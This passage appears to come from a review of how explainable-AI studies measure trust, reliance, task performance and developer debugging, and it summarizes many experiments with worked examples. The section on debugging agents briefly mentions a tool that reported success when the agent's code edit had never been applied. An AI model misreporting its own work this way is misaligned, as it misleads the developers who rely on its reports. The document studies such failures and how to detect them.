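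Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust without asking people to rate it, using records such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best method's estimates correlated at .51 with people's ratings on new data, and none of the methods was good at detecting moments of very high or low trust. A system that tracks only its successes and failures would often estimate its user's trust wrongly.

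### An assistant people rated poorly and still followed

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded both ratings and behavior for the same assistants. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

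The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for an assigned answer. For the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, participants answered again and learned whether they were right. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's first answer. Afterward, participants rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, from 1 to 7. A second experiment with 128 students left out the feedback.

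| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback: rating | With feedback: followed on the fifth | Without feedback: rating | Without feedback: followed on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

With feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer on the fifth question, so the low rating was a poor guide to whether people would ignore the assistant.

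The 61% compares with about 40% who would have switched by chance, according to an estimate by Jones and colleagues. Participants had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, 21% on average. The assistant was "always wrong" only on the first four questions, and on the fifth it was right for about half of the participants. They couldn't know this in advance, but they learned it before they rated the assistant, which may have raised some ratings.

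The three assistants also ranked in the same order by ratings as by behavior, so the ratings were useful for comparing assistants. But they were misleading as estimates of how often people would follow any one of them.

Without feedback, a track record of four wrong answers did not affect whether participants followed the assistant's advice on the fifth question. They followed all three assistants about 90% of the time, and their ratings of whether they would follow the advice did not differ significantly either. They still judged that the always-right assistant had made errors less often than the other two.

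The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the assistant always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of participants followed an assistant that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly. People therefore seem to need feedback to learn from an assistant's record in this setting.

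Some participants in the third experiment saw a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it. People judged the conversational assistant more likely to be mistaken than the hints, but they followed it 42% of the time, compared with 17% for the hints. Apparently, a good argument can persuade people on a particular question even when they doubt its source.

Jones and colleagues compare group averages, so their results don't show how individuals' ratings correlate with their behavior. The participants were also students who had little to lose by being wrong.

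### Why equal trust can lead to different choices

The link is weak partly because reliance depends on how people rate themselves as well as how they rate the system. Patton reviews earlier research suggesting that people use automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task alone. Two doctors who both rate their trust in the tumor program at 70 out of 100 would get the same score on a trust questionnaire. But if one rates her own skill at 90 and the other at 40, the first has reason to overrule the program and the second has reason to follow it.

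Patton's own experiments support this idea. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, perhaps because it didn't lower their self-confidence. But in a task where people detected hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, how demanding people found the task also influenced their use of automation.

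The first and third experiments by Jones and colleagues fit the same pattern. With feedback, 61% of participants followed the always-wrong assistant when they were unsure of their own answer, but 21% did when they were confident. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

People's self-confidence can also fail to reflect their skill, as it did in a study by Victor Riley that Patton cites. In that study, people's accuracy when working alone was unrelated to how much they used automation. A researcher who wants to predict reliance should therefore ask doctors how good they think they are, even if test scores are available.

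Self-reports also differ from reliance because a questionnaire measures trust in the program in general, while each decision is about one image. A doctor can sincerely rate her trust in the program 6 out of 7 and still reject its label for a blurred image. Asking how much she trusts that label would probably predict her choice better, though it would tell researchers less about her attitude to the program.

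The relationship between trust and reliance can look different when comparing people than when following one person over time. These invented figures show three doctors' trust ratings, from 1 to 7, and the share of labels each one accepts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New doctor | Trust 2, accepts 60% | Trust 3, accepts 70% | Trust 4, accepts 80% |
| Experienced doctor | Trust 4, accepts 50% | Trust 5, accepts 60% | Trust 6, accepts 70% |
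| Specialist | Trust 5, accepts 40% | Trust 6, accepts 50% | Trust 7, accepts 60% |

In any one week, the doctors who trust the program more accept fewer of its labels, perhaps because they are more skilled and need less help. Yet each doctor accepts more labels as her own trust grows. A researcher who surveyed the doctors only in week 2 would find evidence that trust reduces reliance, while one who followed each doctor over time would find evidence of the opposite.

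The right comparison depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know which doctors to train about over-reliance needs to compare doctors. A designer who wants to know whether raising trust would raise reliance needs to see how reliance changes when trust does, ideally in an experiment that changes trust. The hospital can answer its question with Patton's average of .15, but the designer can learn little from it.

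### How much measurement error can explain

Even if trust and reliance were closely related, unreliable measures would make the correlation look smaller. Psychologists call this attenuation and describe it with a formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the reliance score)

Trust questionnaires usually have high reliability, so suppose it is .90. The reliance score is less reliable, because researchers often calculate it from only a few decisions. Suppose doctors' real switch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each doctor's score comes from five disagreements with the program, chance adds about as much variation as the real differences between doctors, so the score's reliability is about .49.

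The square root of .90 × .49 is .66, so an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of .15/.66, or about .23. Even after this correction, trust would account for only 5% of the variation in reliance.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of decisions.

| Disagreements per doctor | Reliability of the reliance score | Observed correlation if the true one were 1 | True correlation if the observed one is .15 |
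|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .38 | .40 |
| 5 | .49 | .66 | .23 |
| 20 | .79 | .84 | .18 |

If trust and reliance were the same thing, a study with five disagreements per doctor should still find a correlation of about .66. Measurement error can explain the drop from 1 to .66, but not the drop from .66 to .15, which is 60% of the total. Even with a single decision per doctor, the observed correlation should be .38.

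These reliabilities are assumptions, since Patton does not list them for the studies in her review. If doctors differed less in their real switch rates, the reliance score would be less reliable and the correction larger. For an observed correlation of .15 to reflect a true correlation of .80, the reliance score's reliability would have to be about .04, meaning that almost all of the variation in the score was noise.

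The formula corrects only for random error. Habitual agreement with questionnaire items is consistent, so it raises the reliability estimate. The formula also assumes that trust varies as much among participants as in the wider population. When all participants use the same good system, most may give it similar trust ratings, which lowers the correlation.

### What a trust score supports

Suppose doctors who see the tumor program's written rationales average 5.2 on a 7-point trust scale, and a randomly assigned group without rationales averages 4.6. If the difference is statistically significant, the researcher can conclude that rationales raised the trust doctors reported. But these ratings are not enough to conclude that doctors followed more of the program's labels, or to predict which doctors will. They also don't establish that the higher trust is appropriate, since merely persuasive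 rationales could raise it too.

The difference is still a good reason to look for a change in reliance. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues with feedback, groups with large differences in ratings also differed in behavior. To find out whether this holds for the rationales, the researcher should record each doctor's decisions on at least 20 or so disagreements, separately for correct and incorrect labels. She should ask about trust before some of those decisions and again at the end, and ask how confident the doctors are in their own judgment. She can then calculate how trust correlates with reliance across doctors and, separately, within each doctor, and check both correlations in each group.

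Repeated trust ratings can also help a system decide when to offer an explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason showed some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. When trust was this low, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than in a group that never saw explanations. Always showing explanations did not bring similar improvements. Ratings too imprecise to predict a single choice can therefore still help identify when people need help, at least if people are willing to keep rating their trust.

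Trust may also be worth measuring for its own sake. Patton argues that people who have to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time monitoring it, which leaves less attention for their other work. Two doctors could accept the same labels, one calmly and the other after checking every image twice. Their reliance scores would be identical, but their trust scores might show the hospital that the second doctor is under much more strain.

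## Task performance of people using explanations

Task performance is how well people do the work a system is meant to help with. A hospital that buys the tumor program wants better diagnoses, and its doctors' trust and reliance matter mainly because they affect those diagnoses. Researchers can score performance easily once they know the correct answers, but they can also easily mistake an improvement that came from the system's advice for an effect of the explanation.

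### Outcomes and comparisons

Most experiments measure accuracy, the share of correct decisions. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though a doctor who labels a type 5 tumor as type 1 does far more harm than one who confuses types 2 and 3. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest scores that include the expected harm from each kind of error.

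Researchers can also measure the time each decision takes, including the time spent reading the explanation. They often measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as concentration and time pressure. Another measure is the share of the AI's mistakes that people correct. These outcomes can conflict, since an explanation that lets a doctor work faster may lead her to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

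To interpret any measure of task performance, a researcher needs results for four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the person with both the advice and an explanation.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person with advice, against person alone | The effect of the advice |
| Person with advice and explanation, against person with advice | The added effect of the explanation |
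| Person with advice and explanation, against the better of person alone and AI alone | Whether there is complementary performance |

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy. They use augmentation for the weaker condition that the person does better with the AI than without it. Augmentation may be enough where the law or ethics requires a human decision. Otherwise, a hospital that cares only about accuracy should let the AI decide if the AI alone is more accurate than a doctor using it.

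How much more accurate a person and a program can be together than alone depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a program each label 80 of 100 tumors correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong about four tumors, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 96 right. If they are wrong about the same 20 tumors, choosing between their answers can't improve on 80.

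### When the comparison with advice alone is missing

In another invented study, doctors classify 100 tumors under different conditions.

| Condition | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70 |
| Program alone | 85 |
| Doctors with the program's labels | 80 |
| Doctors with the labels and saliency maps | 79 |

The labels raised the doctors' accuracy by ten points, and adding the maps lowered it by one. A researcher who compared only doctors alone with doctors who had both labels and maps would find a gain of nine points and might credit the maps. Without a score for the program alone, the researcher would also miss that the program does better than any group of doctors.

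*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports experiments with two datasets in which AI predictions generally made people more accurate, but explanations had no clear additional benefit. The researchers point out that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

### Explanations against a confidence score

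Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight earlier studies of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every study, the AI alone did better than people using it. People have little to add when the AI is much better than they are. In the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people alone were off by $331,000 on average, people with the model by $232,000 and the model alone by $200,000.

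Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

| Task | Cases | AI alone | People alone, in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Law-school admission questions | 20 | 65% | 67% |

Of the 1,626 people recruited online, about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave short arguments for the law-school answers. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice. An adaptive version included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus for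 accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved their accuracy over seeing just the AI's answer and confidence.

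The averages combine two opposite effects on the beer reviews and law-school questions, where explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw this explanation did 5% better than the confidence group, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

People also liked some explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, people who saw adaptive explanations written by a human were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, but more of them found the AI useful (70% compared with 57%).

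Every group with AI help saw the confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would improve on the AI's answer alone. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Current models are much more accurate on such tasks, so a researcher repeating the study would need harder questions for people and the AI to be about equally accurate.

### What the meta-analyses found

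*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles on classification tasks. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A third, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 27 articles, also on classification.

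The effects below are in standard deviations. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.60 is a gain of six points.

| Meta-analysis | People with AI, against people alone | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 higher with explanations | 0.07 over advice alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.62 higher with explanations, 0.65 without | No significant difference |
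| Haag | Higher with explanations | A small gain over advice alone |

The 0.59 includes the benefit of the advice as well as that of the explanations. The 0.07 isolates the effect of the explanations, but it comes from only 11 comparisons with 999 observations in total. Schemmer and colleagues also classified confidence scores as explanations, so the main comparison in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, between explanations and confidence scores, does not count toward the 0.07.

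The effect also varies a lot around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Individual studies can therefore still find a benefit, as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) did.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't. This is weaker evidence about explanations than a comparison within one experiment, because the two sets may differ in other ways, such as task difficulty. Their results on complementary performance are more informative. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did 0.54 standard deviations worse when the AI was better than the people, but 0.46 better when the people were better than the AI.

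An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows this contrast with the same design and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI. If so, complementary performance may become rarer on tasks like these as AI improves. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people choose an answer or estimate a number. The average effect for tasks such as writing was positive (0.19), but it was based on only 34 of the 370 effects and was not significantly different from zero.

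Haag's newer analysis supports the earlier conclusion with far more data, comparing explanations with advice alone across 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

In the 2026 used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations added only about two percentage points to the accuracy of people who saw the AI's overall verdict, and even the most accurate group did worse than the AI alone. In the 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model's arguments persuaded more people than its one-line hints did. That comparison used only bad advice, so it can't show whether such arguments raise or lower accuracy overall.

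### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, offered a reason for these results in 2024. They argue that explanations help people make decisions only if the explanations let them verify the AI's recommendation.

For example, if an AI recommends one of four exits from a maze and draws the route to it, a person can trace the route to see whether it crosses a wall. This is much faster than solving the maze, and it works regardless of how the AI found the route.

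A saliency map of a tumor usually doesn't let a doctor check the program's diagnosis. It may show her that the program relied on the ragged edge, but she still has to decide whether that edge indicates type 2 or type 3. A written rationale can have the same problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to explain why a review had received a particular label, and ChatGPT could produce an explanation for either label. A plausible explanation was therefore no evidence that the label was right.

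People may also not bother to check. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, and only about 5% of the sampled answers from the explanation groups mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. This was especially rare for the law-school questions, where checking an argument takes more work.

Some explanations improve people's accuracy without helping them verify the AI's answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalyzed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer. They probably made people follow the AI more often, which improved accuracy because the AI was much better than they were at spotting fake reviews.

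Guo and colleagues object that Fok and Weld overlook how explanations can help people use other information. For example, a warning that the tumor program is often wrong about blurred images could improve a doctor's decisions by making her study those images more carefully, even though it doesn't verify any label. Verification is therefore a good way for an explanation to help, but not the only way.

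### The value an explanation could have

If explanations don't improve accuracy in an experiment, people may have used them badly, or there may have been little to gain. To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker like the one in the decision-theoretic framework for reliance. They define three values:

theoretic value = R(case) − R(none)

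human-complementary value = R(case) − R(human decisions)

behavioral value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information named in the parentheses. With "none", the decision-maker knows only how common each answer is. B is the average score of real people.

Suppose 60 of 100 tumors are type 2 and the rest are type 3. Always answering "type 2" would get 60 right, and an ideal decision-maker who saw the images would get 90. Doctors who see the program's labels get 82 right, and doctors who also see explanations get 84. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the answers from the doctors without explanations could do no better than accept them, and would also get 82 right.

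| Value | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 90 − 60 | 30 |
| Human-complementary | 90 − 82 | 8 |
| Behavioral | 84 − 82 | 2 |

The explanations therefore produced a quarter of the improvement that was still possible. If doctors with labels alone had scored 89, even a perfect explanation could have added only one point, and the experiment would have been a poor test of explanations.

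The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a task, because an explanation adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case. To compare explanation methods, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation but not the case. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, example-based explanations contained more useful information than feature attributions, but all the explanations contained much less than the X-rays.

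In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the review tasks from Bansal and colleagues, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations would have shown this before the main study. Their method requires labeled cases, and for images or text the result depends partly on how the researcher groups similar cases.

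### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with four conditions need many participants, which makes simulated participants attractive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 multimodal models (language models that can also process images) on adaptations of five human studies. They measured how closely each model's ranking of the conditions matched people's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

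| Adapted study | Human result | Models with a positive correlation | Models with the exact order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | Counterfactual explanations best, then causal, then none | 13 | 8 |
| Predicting incomes | AI with similar examples best, then no AI, then AI with saliency | 14 | 4 |
| Improving a classifier | Combined explanations best, then data-based, then model-based | 12 | 6 |
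| Choosing a movie | Average ratings of six conditions | 14 | 0 |
| Changing a loan application | People less willing to make costlier changes | 14 | Not applicable |

These results are better than chance but less impressive than they look, because three conditions have only six possible orders and half of them give a positive correlation. Some of the human orders are also uncertain. For example, the first row uses the drunk-driving study by Warren and colleagues, in which the counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the causal group.

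Success on one task did not carry over to others. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for predicting incomes, but their orders correlated negatively with the human one for improving a classifier. In a second prediction task, about people's professions, the models were so accurate without help that advice could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results.

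The income study also can't isolate the effect of explanations, because its control condition had no AI advice. Models reproduced large differences between conditions more often than small ones, and the added effect of explanations is usually small. Simulated participants are therefore likely to be least dependable for the comparison that researchers of explanations most need, between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone.

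A model that ranks the conditions in the same order as human results do may still not respond as individual people do. Suppose explanations raise new doctors' accuracy from 60% to 70% but lower specialists' accuracy from 90% to 86%. If the two groups are equally large, the average rises from 75% to 78%. A model whose simulated doctors all improve from 75% to 78% would reproduce both averages, and a hospital that relied on it would give explanations to specialists who do better without them.

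If a model is asked the same question 100 times, its answers may not vary the way 100 people's answers would, because the variation comes from random sampling. To validate the model's individual responses, a researcher would have to give people and models the same cases, then check whether both make the same mistakes and whether explanations help and harm the same kinds of users.

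## Studies with developers and data scientists

A doctor who uses the tumor program makes decisions about one patient at a time, while the program's developer decides whether it is fit for any patient and what to fix if it isn't. Studies with people who build models therefore need to measure whether participants find defects, diagnose the causes correctly and make sound decisions about deployment, and how long they take.

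A developer can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. Suppose the program relies on the ruler next to the tumor. One developer notices bad labels on images from a new hospital but blames the hospital's camera, so her repair leaves the defect in place. Another sees the ruler highlighted on a saliency map but releases the program anyway because its accuracy is high. Time is hard to interpret without the other outcomes, because developers can finish fastest by approving everything.

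### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well participants detect defects:

hit rate = defective items reported as defective / all defective items

false-alarm rate = sound items reported as defective / all sound items

In a hypothetical study, developers examine 20 versions of the tumor program, and the researcher has planted a defect in ten of these versions. One group sees only the labels, another also sees saliency maps, and a third sees a ranking of features by overall importance.

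| | Labels only | Saliency maps | Feature ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective versions reported (of 10) | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound versions reported (of 10) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Correct release decisions (of 20) | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Defects with the right cause named (of 10) | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Developers catch more flawed versions with the maps but also become suspicious of sound ones, so their release decisions are no better than with labels alone. The maps are still best for diagnosis, because they can show the ruler. A study that included only flawed versions could not measure false alarms, and a participant who rejected every version would get a perfect score.

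False alarms matter more when defects are rare. If ten of 100 versions were defective, developers with maps would report eight of those and 45 of the 90 sound ones, so 15% of their reports would be right, compared with 31% for developers with the feature ranking.

### What data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built six common problems into an exercise. The exercise used US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000.

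Eleven data scientists explored the data and answered questions about it. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so charts can show everything the model does. Five used a more complex model with SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
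| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features for education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four wide bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model based on 20 errors | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, though these counts give 2.6. That average is generous because any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, and the questions about the last two problems nearly gave them away. For the four problems planted in the data, the hit rate was 11 out of 44, or 25%. The researchers did not score suspicions about sound parts of the data, so no false-alarm rate can be calculated.

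Participants were nevertheless confident. On a 7-point scale, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. One noticed the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was faithful to the model and showed the defect, but this participant took the spike as a fact about income.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed to matter most. The rearranged charts lowered confidence in the model but did not significantly change ratings of how reasonable the explanations were or whether the model was ready to deploy. Only 18% of all participants rated the model's readiness as low.

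Most participants also misread the charts. One axis of each chart showed a score for how much a feature contributed to the prediction. Depending on the chart, 2% to 6% of participants described this score accurately, and about half did not understand it at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the true answer.

Participants' confidence correlated at .49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature was third most important. But people can read a ranking off a chart without knowing what the score means, so confidence was a better sign of chart reading than of understanding the model.

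GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. Because the two tools explained different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the charts.

### Judging whether a classifier is ready to sell

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs with a classifier's labels and saliency maps, rated the classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for their rating.

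One classifier was sound, another had random values in its final layer, and a third was trained on random labels. A fourth was trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles. In the last condition, a sound classifier had to label breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants rejected the classifiers with random values or random labels, and the one given unknown breeds, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. They rarely cited the maps. The classifier that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge because it could label a beagle correctly as long as the canyon was in the background. Most participants said its maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended selling it anyway.

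The average ratings differed between three methods of making the maps:

| Method | Sound classifier | Classifier relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too strong for two of the methods, where the defect lowered ratings by more than 1.5 points. But with Integrated Gradients, participants rated the defective classifier slightly higher than the sound one. The study had no group without maps, so ratings may also have dropped because participants saw the odd backgrounds in the photographs.

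The researchers acknowledge that the reliance on labels may not carry over to other tasks. Most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard, but an engineer who can't read X-rays would not notice a wrong diagnosis.

A larger study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations. Of its 200 participants, about half had trained a model. The researchers warned some of them that a classifier might rely on accidental patterns. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

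| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a classifier's output depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes. Only these scores led people to reject the defective classifier, and only after a warning. The warning also lowered their ratings of the sound classifier from 4 to 3. People who saw influential training images gave both classifiers a 3, so those images made them more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

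*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods, based on an automated measure of whether explanations can reveal unknown accidental patterns. But an engineer may not notice a difference that a program can detect. In the 2020 study, automated tests also confirmed that the maps highlighted the backgrounds, yet participants still disagreed about whether to sell the classifier.

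### Does expertise protect against over-reliance?

For a developer, over-reliance can mean approving a faulty model because its explanations look reasonable. The 2020 survey of data scientists gives some evidence that experience helps. People with more machine-learning experience were less confident that the model was reasonable, but the correlation was weak (−.27), and experience accounted for about 7% of the variation. One participant with four years of experience saw no problems in the rearranged charts, while another with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

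In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, who analyzed a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Those with static explanation charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those with ordinary data-science tools, which would look like a large benefit if only time were measured, but their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem, and they took more mental effort.

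Prior experience did not prevent these errors. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more skeptical. This result is exploratory and doesn't show that making people doubt themselves would improve their answers.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on the Titanic data. Novices then answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and experts 74.2%, and the two groups were similarly confident. The difference is less than one question and smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show that novices are better. Novices studied the SHAP charts closely and risked relying on them too much. Experts formed hypotheses first and consulted the charts selectively, which made them more critical but more rigid.

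The "experts" were also fairly young, as all participants were aged 21 to 30, and they qualified mainly through a test of AI literacy. Naqvi and colleagues had discarded an earlier round of recruitment because most of the high scorers they interviewed knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Other online studies of "practitioners" may include such people undetected.

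General expertise seems to offer little protection, if any. Knowing which defect to look for may help more, but in the 2022 classifier study it helped with only one type of explanation.

### Debugging AI agents

Several 2026 studies concern agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools such as a file editor. The record of those steps, called a trace, shows developers what the agent did but not necessarily why.

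Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, tested a debugger that summarizes each step an agent takes in a sentence and shows every change it made to the code. Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates took part, half with the debugger and half with raw logs. They answered 14 questions about one agent's trace, then had 12 minutes each to find bugs in the programs that ran two other agents.

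| | Raw logs | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs identified | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Comprehension scores barely differed, so testing only comprehension would have missed the possible benefit for debugging. In one task, a tool reported success although the agent's edit had never reached the code. The debugger made this easy to see by showing that the code hadn't changed.

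Hutter and Pradel describe the difference in bugs found as statistically significant. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about .07 for the combined results, even if it treats each person's two attempts as independent. Participants also knew that every trace contained a bug, so the study did not measure false alarms.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares a chart of a coding agent's trace with ordinary logs in a controlled study. The chart improved accuracy and efficiency when people had to understand what the agent had done and diagnose its errors. In the Titanic experiment, by contrast, people with charts spent less time but gave less accurate answers. One possible reason is that a SHAP chart needs more interpretation than a trace, which records what happened.

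Before building the tool, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. The interviewees doubted agents' summaries of their own work and wanted to see what the agents had actually done. They also complained that logs show symptoms, such as a failed command, but not the cause.

Diagnoses are harder to score when nobody knows the cause. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of a tool for diagnosing multi-agent systems, had no agreed correct answers, so participants had to cite evidence for the failures they reported. They did not test their proposed fixes, so a convincing diagnosis could still have been wrong.

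There is even less evidence about tools for inspecting the internals of language models. *DECODE* (2026) helps researchers find bad explanations of the 16,384 features extracted from a model's internal activity. Language models both write and grade these explanations. Its human evaluation was a case study with three experts. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) collected only subjective ratings after short sessions. Neither evaluation can show that such tools help developers find more defects.

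### Planted and real defects

Planting a defect gives the researcher a known answer, but the defect may be unusually easy or hard to find. The problems in the census data came from interviews, so they resemble real ones in kind. But six in one exercise is probably more than most datasets contain, and each had its own question.

The defects in the image studies were extreme. In the dog study, every training photograph had its background replaced. In the 2022 study, a classifier counted as defective only if adding the accidental pattern changed its prediction to the associated label for more than 85% of suitable images. Real models may rely on such a pattern only partly, or on one that nobody can see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. In their own automated tests, saliency methods did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background.

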